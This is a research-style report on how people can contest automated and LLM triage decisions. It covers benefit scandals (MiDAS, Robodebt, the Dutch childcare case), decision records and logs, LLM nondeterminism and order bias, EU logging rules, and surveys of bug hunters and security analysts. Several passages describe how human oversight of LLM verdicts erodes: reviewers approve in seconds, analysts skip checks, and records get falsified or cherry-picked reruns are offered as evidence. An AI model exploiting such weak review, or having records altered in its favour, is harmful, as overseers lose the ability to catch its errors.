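Even complete appeal figures would miss patients whose doctors never requested authorization, because those patients have no refusal to appeal. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed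 after the first three months. The researchers could not tell how much of the missing care was wasteful and how much was necessary. Companies probably refused some of it, but some doctors may have decided that a request was not worth the paperwork.

### Three failures of appeal

In three benefit scandals, claimants had a right to appeal, but errors continued for years. In Michigan, many people did not learn of the decision in time to appeal. In Australia, claimants won appeals, but the government carried on as before. In the Netherlands, the courts applied a harsh rule.

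**MiDAS.** From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud. When a claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had deliberately given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

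Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some claimants first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, long after the deadline. A group of claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings a few months later. The state's auditor then issued critical reports.

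The agency later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings. It reversed 85% of those the software made alone and 44% of those made with a person's involvement. Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. But 44% is still far too high an error rate for fraud findings.

From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as **Robodebt**, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, if they did not supply better information, spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

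People received letters saying that their records did not match and asking them to confirm or correct their income online. In practice, they had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. They could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, where members ruled from 2017 onwards that averaged income could not prove a debt. These rulings did not stop the scheme. They were unpublished and applied only to the person who had brought the case, and the government did not appeal them, which might have led to a public ruling against it.

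The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, when it conceded that one woman's debt was unlawful. A legal aid service had backed her Federal Court case. The following year, the government agreed to refund about A$720 million. An operator that settles or accepts defeat in individual cases can therefore keep applying an unlawful rule to everyone else, unless somebody compiles the outcomes.

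In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims officials should check, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could see that a claim had a high score but not why. Many parents received demands for documents without learning exactly what was missing. A small mistake could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

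Parents could object and then go to court. The tax authority took a long time over objections and withheld relevant documents, so parents often did not know what they had to answer. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also accepted the authority's view that the law required parents to repay everything, so a parent could get a full hearing and still lose.

The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2017. A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually exposed the wider problem. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The parents could not have challenged the risk model through an ordinary appeal because they did not know it had selected them.

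### Whether people learn that software ranked them

Claimants still rarely know when a model has selected their case. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and an official makes the decision. An internal analysis, released in 2024 after a freedom of information request, found that the model's selections differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality, which an individual claimant would have had no way to discover.

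The department also used software to choose housing benefit claims for review. Figures published in 2024 showed that about two-thirds of the claims the software marked as high-risk were correct, so some 200,000 people were checked unnecessarily over three years. Finding a problem in one claim out of three may be much better than checking at random, but people whose claims were correct still had to answer the department's questions and had no refusal that they could appeal.

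Ranking can also help people. The department has used software to read claimants' letters and move those from vulnerable people up the queue. If the software misses a sign of distress, the letter waits like report C, and its writer does not know that it might have gone first. The *Guardian* reported in January 2025 that the department was not telling claimants about the system. The American fast track for disability claims raises the same problem, since applicants cannot appeal the decision not to select them.

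Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people officials should consider for enforcement action. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. Because rejecting a recommendation took more work, a low override rate would be especially hard to interpret. People were not specifically told that the tool had processed their case.

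An earlier Home Office system gave visa applications a green, amber or red rating, partly on the basis of nationality, and red applications got more scrutiny. The Home Office dropped the system in August 2020 after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in court. As in the Dutch scandal, the challenge had to come from outsiders who could look beyond a single case.

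Spain's police risk scores have more immediate consequences. Only 35% of the women in Eticas' small sample knew their own score. A woman who knew the police had rated her risk as low could tell them about a threat they had not recorded, or make her own plans because she could not count on much protection. Keeping the score from her has little obvious benefit, as long as the police can tell her without the man finding out.

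Secrecy is easier to justify for fraud checks, but an agency could still tell people that software had selected their claim and show them the facts it had on record, as with C's reporter. Someone whose claim was under investigation because of an old address could then correct the address before payments stopped.

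## Logs and audits of triage decisions

Anyone judging a challenge to a triage decision needs to know how the operator reached that decision. Brandes (2026) says in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often the step in between. Brandes argues that the decision record and the items it cites should be enough for a reader to explain the outcome, see what it can be relied on for, work through the decision again, and challenge it.

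### What a decision record has to contain

The record of an automatic closure needs to include the report exactly as the software received it, the model version, the full prompt, the verdict and the reasons. The prompt matters because it contains the rules the model was supposed to follow. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an alert-triage system whose final prompt includes a warning that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps with no further human review, and a rule that failing to find related threats is not enough to justify that verdict. If the system closed an alert only because its searches found nothing, an analyst could use the prompt to show that the closure broke this rule. Without the prompt, the analyst might think the reason was sound.

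A merge also needs the canonical report as it stood at the time, the similarity score, the threshold and the alternatives that the software rejected. A short record for report B might look like this, if an LLM had to confirm the match before the software merged the two reports:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | B merged into A on March 3 at 14:02; no separate handling |
| Input | B as submitted, with its attachments |
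| Canonical report | A, second version |
| Similarity | Distance 0.12; limit for merging 0.20 |
| Rejected alternatives | Merge with report D (distance 0.18, different file); keep B separate |
| Models and prompt | Exact versions and settings; full prompt; candidates shown in the order A, D |
| Rule | Merge only if both reports have the same root cause |
| Verdict and reason | Duplicate: same function, same file, both describe memory corruption |
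| Human action | Reviewer 12 approved after nine seconds without opening A |
| Not established | That the fix for A also fixes B |
| How to challenge | Explain a different root cause, or send an input that still fails after the fix; a reviewer new to both reports decides |

B's reporter would have a strong case for a proper comparison of the two flaws. The rule requires the same root cause, but the LLM's reason does not mention one, and the reviewer never opened A. The flaws could still be the same. If the operator had stored only "duplicate of A, approved by a reviewer", B's reporter could not have shown either gap in the decision.

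Requiring operators to fill in a form does not guarantee a useful record. Brandes took made-up records in a format designed for this purpose and emptied every field the format allowed to be empty. All 19 fields that answered the important questions were blank, and the records still passed validation. Brandes also rewrote a truthful record so that a split vote looked unanimous. The altered record passed every automatic check, including stricter ones that rejected the blank records.

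Detecting that kind of falsehood takes evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the decision-maker did not write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records, in one case by changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. An operator could make such changes harder by sending B's reporter a hash of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the record later. The hash would not help if the record was false from the start.

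### Recording a place in the queue

C's record also needs a snapshot of the queue and a log of the reports that later moved ahead of C. The snapshot need only list case numbers, scores and the version of the ranking rule, as long as the operator keeps the reports themselves.

Suppose reviewers read 100 reports a week and 90 new ones overtake C. After 12 weeks, C has moved from 400th to 280th, which looks like slow but steady progress, but the log would show that 1,080 reports had overtaken it. An independent reviewer could check a random 50 of these. If 20 of the 50 belonged below C because their scores were inflated, then only about 54 reports a week should have overtaken it, and someone should have read C in the ninth week.

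### Why an LLM may not repeat its decision

An operator without a record of a decision cannot reliably reproduce it by running the case again. Unlike most ordinary software, an LLM can give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

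The differences arise as follows:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.
2. A server processes several people's requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is.
3. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request.
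4. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Whether the software merges B could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the output.

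*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of temperature-zero runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. These figures count any difference in the text, including changes of wording, which often make no difference to the person affected by the decision.

*MARS* (2026), a study of malware triage, measured how often verdicts changed between runs. Three models each classified 59 files ten times with each of three methods, mostly at a temperature of 0.1. The share of files that got the same verdict all ten times ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model, method and type of file. Some verdicts changed only between "suspicious" and "malicious", both of which raise an alert. But in the least consistent setup, nearly half of the files raised an alert in some runs and not in others.

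Two runs will usually agree more often than ten runs will all agree. In a separate test on malicious files, *MARS* compared 1,759 pairs of runs on identical evidence and found that 2% of the pairs disagreed on whether to raise an alert. At that rate, rerunning 10,000 such decisions would change about 200.

Operators can make an LLM's outputs reproducible by fixing the order of calculations. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test with another model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes using reproducible processing only for the requests that need it, so a triage team could reserve it for closures and merges. The team would have to turn it on before making the decision, because turning it on during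 an appeal cannot recreate an earlier run.

It would also have to keep the same model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may change the model behind a name without telling customers. Providers also sometimes withdraw models. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services do not currently guarantee identical outputs.

### The order in which a model sees the candidates

An LLM that looks for duplicates may see several earlier reports at once, and their order can affect which one it chooses. Recent papers have measured this on other tasks:

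- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers to 29 questions and usually preferred the one it saw first on 21 of them. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.
- In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model chose the best image from a small set. In one version of the test, changing the order of the images changed its choice on 54% of 300 prompts.
- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates and found that they increasingly favoured those near the start as the list grew.

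Even the order of the scoring criteria can affect a model's rankings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with the criteria in a fixed order and in a balanced mix of orders. The top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases, even with the least biased model.

None of these papers tested bug reports, and a strong current model may be less sensitive to order. An operator can check its own system by shuffling the candidates. In the image test, the model chose the same image in every order for 46% of prompts, and it beat random choice by more than twice as much on those prompts as it did overall. A triage team could automatically merge reports that get the same match in every order and send the rest to a person.

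### What a repeat run can settle

Suppose B's reporter appeals, and the operator runs the comparison ten more times. The LLM calls B a duplicate six times and a separate flaw four times. This inconsistency is a good reason for a person to look at B, much like the disagreement between equally good models that Freiesleben and colleagues discuss. But the new runs don't show why the software merged B in March, and even ten matching runs wouldn't prove that the merge was right.

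Rerunning a case tests whether the AI's output is stable, but only the stored record can show how the AI handled it originally. If operators could use a new run as evidence of the original, they could rerun the case until they got the answer they wanted. An appeal body should ask for every run, including those that don't support the operator's position.

The same variation affects Stewart's proposed right to test altered inputs, so B's reporter should submit the original several times before changing a word, to see how much the result varies when the text stays the same.

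Some designs make part of the decision repeatable. In one method that *MARS* tested, an LLM listed claims about a file, and a fixed formula turned them into a verdict. When the researchers reran the formula, they got the same result for all 9,456 stored verdicts, including 2,366 based on claims from two models that providers had since withdrawn. This showed that the formula had been applied correctly, but not that the LLM's claims were true.

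That method was also less accurate than having the LLMs give verdicts directly, which did better in all 30 comparisons, by a median of 12 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Someone whose report is waiting would probably prefer a better decision to one that is easier to recalculate. An operator can use the more accurate method and still store its inputs, verdict and reasons.

### Logging duties in the EU

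The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

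The European Union's July 2026 amendments also postponed these duties, to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The exceptions described earlier apply to systems already in use. These rules do not cover content moderation or most security queues.

The logging rule's stated purposes are to identify risks and major changes to a system and to help providers and users monitor it, not to support appeals. The act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Benefits offices have no such list, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Two technical standards should help, but neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026,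 *Two standards, one architecture*).

An office could log the time, model version and score for each claim without recording which other claims were waiting then. Such a log might be enough to detect that the software had started to malfunction, but not to judge whether a particular claimant should have been seen earlier.

The act requires organisations to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Six months can be too short. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its fraud findings long after making many of them, and the evidence would have been much weaker if the agency had deleted its records after six months. For a system that helps decide benefit claims, an appropriate period should cover the deadline for appealing and the time needed to finish the appeal.

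### Audits of real records

The Digital Services Act's transparency database is the largest public collection of moderation decisions, with more than 4.7 billion entries by November 2026. Platforms submit a statement of reasons each time they restrict content or an account. Brandes checked whether the database's format could record answers to ten questions that a decision record should cover. The format allowed full answers to four, including who decided and what restriction resulted, and partial answers to two. It had no field for why the matter was uncertain, what the restriction depended on, whether someone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

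Platforms may have given users the information on challenges that is missing from the database. The law requires it in the statement that the platform sends to the user, which Brandes did not examine. But a researcher who sees only the database cannot check whether users received it.

Brandes then examined one real statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of the statements, no free-text field explained what about the item broke the rule. Under a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. In the remaining statement, the platform said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions without using them. The developer could contest that by showing where the extension used them, but someone told only that they broke the terms of service has to guess what to dispute.

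Some entries were unreliable. One platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know the content's date and had copied the decision date so that it could upload the statement. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might grade some differently. The sample also gives a small marketplace the same weight as Reddit.

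A much larger study, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), also found problems with reliability. It analysed the 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and found many inconsistencies, most of all in the data from X. Even billions of records are of limited use to an auditor if platforms fill in the same fields differently.

The New South Wales state auditor found that Revenue NSW, which collects fines, had not revisited its risk assessments for garnishee orders since 2023, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. These orders take money from a person's wages or bank account. The auditor also told the agency to write down how accurate it expected its automated systems to be. Without such a standard, the agency could know a system's error rate and still have no agreed point at which to stop using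 it.

In a wider review of 26 large NSW agencies, the state's auditor found that many did not consistently register their uses of AI (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*). Auditors cannot sample decisions from systems that are not listed.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it examined failed to meet basic requirements. The State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) recommended better traceability and documentation as part of its advice on information security. That audit, carried out with 11 European audit offices, compared how prepared governments were and did not test individual decisions.

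### What logs can reveal about human review

Logs can also help an auditor tell whether reviewers are really checking the software's decisions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording their authority, when they must intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Four measures can add to this, but each is easy to misread:

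| Measure | Possible warning sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers approve merges in seconds | The reports were exact copies |
| Agreement with the software | Reviewers almost never disagree | The software is almost always right |
| Reversals on appeal | Many appeals succeed | People appeal only the clearest mistakes |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss most of them | The planted errors were unusually difficult |

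The agreement rate and the catch rate on planted errors are more useful together. Suppose reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 merges and reject ten, all of which were mistakes. The 99% agreement rate could reflect excellent software or reviewers who miss errors. Suppose the same reviewers also saw 25 planted errors and caught five. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 50 of the 1,000 merges were wrong and 40 of those got through. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 9% to 39%, so between about 16 and 100 wrong merges could have got through.

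For merges, it also helps to log whether the reviewer opened the canonical report. A reviewer who never opened it could not have compared its root cause with that of the report being merged into it, though a reviewer can also leave a report open for ten minutes without reading it.

An auditor could start with Splunk's counts of changed verdicts and reopened cases. Nitu also tracks cases with missing evidence. Splunk's AI may call a report a duplicate only with proof that it shares the earlier report's root cause and affected operation. If that proof is missing or conflicting, the AI does not post a verdict. B's merge should have failed this test. Nitu dismisses claims of "99% confidence" unless they come with a defined set of cases, known answers and measured errors.

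Auditors should count reopened cases by the month of the original decision. By December, people have had 11 months to object to a closure from January but only one to object to a closure from November, so a recent fall in reopenings may mean only that the objections have not arrived yet. The log should also record why a verdict changed. A reviewer who reopens a case because of a new crash report may have made no mistake the first time, but one who reopens it after reading a report that was already available probably did.

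### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Detailed records could do harm if they leaked. A benefits record may contain medical information, and B's record describes two flaws that would be useful to attackers. Logs of how long each reviewer spends on a case could also be used to monitor staff.

The operator can reduce these risks by giving different people different versions of the record. B's reporter would get a short letter like the one described earlier. If the reporter appealed, an independent reviewer could read the full record in confidence. The public would see only totals, such as the number of merges and the share reversed. Once A's patch was public, the operator would usually have little reason to withhold A from B's reporter.

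The same approach works for ranks. A reviewer can check 50 reports that overtook C without seeing their authors' names, and C's reporter does not need to see the reports. For staff times, the operator could publish figures for the whole team and show individual times only to the independent reviewer.

The amended AI Act gives limited access of this kind. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation made under the act through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. A claimant cannot use this power directly, but could ask an equality body to investigate.

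Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If each record took up 200 kilobytes, a queue of 10,000 reports a month would produce 2 gigabytes of records a month. Saving a list of 5,000 waiting cases with each new report, at 100 bytes per case, would add half a megabyte each time, or 5 gigabytes a month. A year of both would fit on an ordinary laptop. At 200 kilobytes each, records of the 112 million items that TikTok removed in six months would take up about 22 terabytes, which is manageable for a company that stores video.

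Independent reviewers' time is scarce, and a volunteer project could not pay someone to check every disputed merge. A platform such as HackerOne could keep the records and share one reviewer among many projects. The reviewer would need to be free to rule against the platform's paying customers, and someone outside the platform should check a sample of the rulings.

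## Surveys and interviews with the people involved

A log can show that nobody appealed a closure, but researchers have to ask people why. The person may have agreed with the closure, missed the notice or thought an appeal was pointless. The answers can't establish whether the decision was wrong, because someone whose report was wrongly closed as a duplicate may complain to an interviewer with as much conviction as someone whose report was a true duplicate.

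### Slow replies and disputed reports

The most detailed study of bug hunters, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), predates today's AI triage. In 2019 the researchers asked 56 hunters, found through social media, mailing lists and chat channels, to list what affected their work. A second group of 159 then rated the 54 factors that emerged. Most of this group probably joined after the researchers sent direct messages to 586 hunters whose reports had appeared publicly between January and June 2020. The researchers also interviewed 24 people from the two surveys.

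The researchers used the ratings to give each factor a "worth". If two problems have worths *a* and *b*, the chance that a hunter considers the first more serious is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Slow or missing replies had the highest worth, 0.130, followed by unwelcome responses, such as a lowered severity rating, at 0.120. Duplicates had a worth of 0.078, so on this model a hunter would consider slow or missing replies more serious than duplicates 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.078) = 62.5% of the time.

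C's reporter therefore has a more common complaint than B's, but waiting does not necessarily do more harm than wrong merges. Some interviewees accepted duplicates as inevitable, and most duplicate decisions may well be right.

Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation, usually about whether a flaw counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight said that staff had misunderstood reports, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. One said that a company had closed valid reports without giving a reason and had not replied to the hunter's comments on them. Each interviewee had time to discuss only some of the factors, so these counts don't estimate how common each experience is.

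Four hunters said that being added to the original report reassured them that a duplicate decision was honest, even if they earned nothing. On HackerOne, clients can refuse to add them.

Bug bounty hunters care about how companies respond. YesWeHack's *2026 Report* (2026) includes a survey of 245 hunters on its bounty platform. When choosing a programme, 68% considered its reputation, such as whether it was known for quick and fair responses, while 51% considered high bounties. The question combined speed with fairness, so it is unclear which mattered more.

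Surveys like these mostly miss people who have given up. Akgul and colleagues recruited many hunters because they had a public report, so those hunters had succeeded at least once. A hunter who sent one report, waited six months and never tried again would probably not be in either sample.

### Trust in mediation

Thirteen of the 56 hunters in the first survey listed mediation as a useful feature of bounty platforms, but the second group gave it a worth of only 0.051, compared with 0.156 for easy payment. In the interviews, eight people were negative about mediation and five were positive. Those who liked it said mediators helped companies understand technical points. Four interviewees thought platforms favoured the companies that paid them, and two had requested mediation and got no response.

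A mediator can also look biased when it has a good reason to defer to a company. Adrien Jeanneau of YesWeHack says its triagers need to trust a customer who knows things about the technology that they don't. This trust makes sense when judging severity, which depends partly on how the company uses the product. But a reporter who cannot see that information cannot tell a sound refusal from a favour to a paying client. Disputes like B's are easier to settle openly, because both sides can see whether the program still crashes after the fix for A.

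### Reputation and unreported flaws

Hunters in the second survey rated reputation as one of the least important benefits of bug bounties. Reputation probably matters more now. According to a 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, HackerOne changed its triage that year to prioritise researchers with a strong record, so reports from others wait longer.

A rejected report can worsen that record, so a wrong closure could delay the same person's next report. This is a reason for them to contest the closure, but also a reason for other people not to send a report that might be rejected. Even in the older study, two interviewees said they might keep quiet about a bug to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope.

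Bounty platforms have asked hunters about flaws they never reported:

- In HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), nearly two-thirds had withheld a bug, and 38% blamed "threatening legal language".
- In its *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), half had withheld one. Of those, 27% said the company had been unresponsive or difficult before, and another 27% said there was no channel for reporting.
- In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), based on more than 2,000 responses, 65% had withheld a flaw because there was no clear way to report it.

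These figures do not show that the lack of channels is getting worse. HackerOne's 27% applies to only half of its respondents, so it represents about 14% of the total. That is far below Bugcrowd's 65%, but Bugcrowd asked directly about this one reason. The questions also cover a hunter's whole career and companies with no bounty programme. Both platforms sell reporting channels, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

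Some independent evidence supports the complaint. For *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of vulnerability disclosure in Germany, researchers emailed 26 companies at the standard address, "security@" followed by the company's domain. Twelve of the emails bounced, though some of those companies may take reports through a web form.

### When analysts check the AI

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. They recruited participants through industry contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Only seven were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers or specialists who test defences by simulating attacks.

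Most interviewees wanted a person to check an LLM's output before it took effect, and one said experienced colleagues cross-checked the output by hand. A few admitted they did not always check. Interviewees said heavy workloads and time pressure encouraged analysts to accept the output as a shortcut. They also blamed fatigue, habit, inexperience, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with an AI.

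Time pressure can also affect which questions analysts ask an LLM. Many interviewees valued its help with unfamiliar systems, particularly when they were in a hurry, but that is when they are least able to notice a mistake. By contrast, one manager described an LLM that kept flagging scheduled overnight backups as possible data theft. Anyone who knew the schedule could dismiss those alerts immediately.

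The interviews cannot establish how often analysts skip a check. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how carefully they validate output, so more than a few may skip it. Some of the most worrying accounts were predictions. In one, which the researchers classed as an expectation, a manager described staff skipping a review because the LLM had been working well, then repeatedly skipping it until the LLM was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

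A majority thought that LLMs should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Bono's experiment gives a reason for caution, because analysts who saw the AI's verdicts corrected fewer than half of its false alarms. One analyst wasn't worried about software locking an account by accident, since an administrator could unlock it the next day, but even that mistake could harm an employee who lost a day's work.

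HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* surveyed 111 security leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Only 10% had a formal framework for who is responsible when AI gets a security decision wrong. Without one, an employee with a good case against a decision may not find anyone who will take responsibility for changing it.

### The help that claimants need

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people pursued land ownership claims in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious obstacles to contesting decisions and relied on intermediaries such as lawyers and NGO workers to overcome them. The researchers call for "accompaniment", an idea from global health in which a helper supports someone for as long as they need it. They also want public services to do more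 to prevent wrongful denials, so that fewer people have to appeal.

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 AI policy experts from European universities and public institutions, recruited through the researchers' networks, referrals and invitations. The experts considered an algorithm that French welfare offices use to detect fraud, from the viewpoint of a fictional claimant it had flagged. One said people cannot properly exercise a right to contest without assistance. The experts thought individual challenges had less potential to change a system than collective ones, such as class actions.

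Another expert predicted that institutions that handled contestation properly would be "submerged by requests". Whether this happens depends on who gets help to appeal. In the earlier example of 5,000 closures, 100 were wrong and 4,900 were right. If help raised the appeal rate for wrong closures from 60% to 90%, reviewers would get only 30 more appeals. If it also raised the rate for correct closures from 10% to 20%, they would get another 490. An adviser who can tell people honestly that they have no case therefore spares reviewers unnecessary appeals, as well as helping claimants.

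*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on AI ethics. Of 116 public submissions, 65 mentioned contestability or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. Companies and industry associations, which may have to run appeals, wrote 29 of the 65, while individuals and community organisations wrote ten.

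Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but saw it as a way to protect individuals and thought it required the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Those processes would do little for someone in C's position, who has no decision to challenge.

### Users who did not appeal

In a 2018 study summarised by Lyons and colleagues, Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many of them had trouble doing so. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got an answer.

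Some of the other 289 people could not appeal because their platforms had no appeals process. Large platforms in the EU must now offer one, so a new survey there should find fewer people in that position. It would need to distinguish people who accepted the decision from those who did not know they could appeal and those who expected to be ignored. A platform that counted all three groups as satisfied would overestimate its own accuracy.

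### How the groups compare

The table combines these interviews and surveys with the rules and practices described earlier. For analysts, a challenge means overriding the software.

| | Bug reporters | Security analysts | Claimants | Moderated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowing that a decision was made** | Usually hear about a closure, but not why a report is still waiting | See the verdicts they review, but rarely look at alerts the AI has closed | Often do not know that software selected or ranked them | Usually hear about a removal, but may not know that nobody read their report |
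| **Knowing how to challenge it** | Platforms publish procedures, but some companies are hard to contact | Can change a verdict if they know enough to doubt it | Often need a lawyer or other helper | Often had no instructions in the 2018 study |
| **Expecting a fair hearing** | Divided over mediators whom companies pay | Often have no clear rule on who is responsible | May doubt that one challenge will change the system | May expect silence if earlier appeals went unanswered |
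| **Fearing the consequences** | A closure can damage their standing and delay later reports | May get the blame for a missed attack | May need the same agency again | In the EU, can lose access to complaints if they file many baseless ones |

Fear is the hardest of the four to measure. The hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated legal threats as the second least important challenge, although 38% of those in HackerOne's 2020 survey said they had stayed silent because of legal language. One likely explanation is that hunters avoid companies that might sue them, and so never have a decision from those companies to appeal. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees said programmes without a promise not to sue were risky, and six would not consider working on them.

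For claimants, the entry in the last row is only a possible motive. Someone who depends on the same office for next month's payment has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with it, but they may have stayed silent because the letter confused them.

An operator could learn more by asking people about particular cases and having an independent reviewer recheck the same cases. Suppose it did this for 200 unappealed closures, and 40 of the people said they had not expected a fair hearing. If the reviewer found ten errors in those 40 cases and four in the other 160, most of the errors in the sample would have gone unappealed because of distrust. If the reviewer found only one error in the 40, regaining those people's trust would correct few decisions, though it would be worthwhile for other reasons. The operator would also have to recheck the cases of people who did not answer the survey, since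 people who ignored the decision letter may well ignore the survey too.
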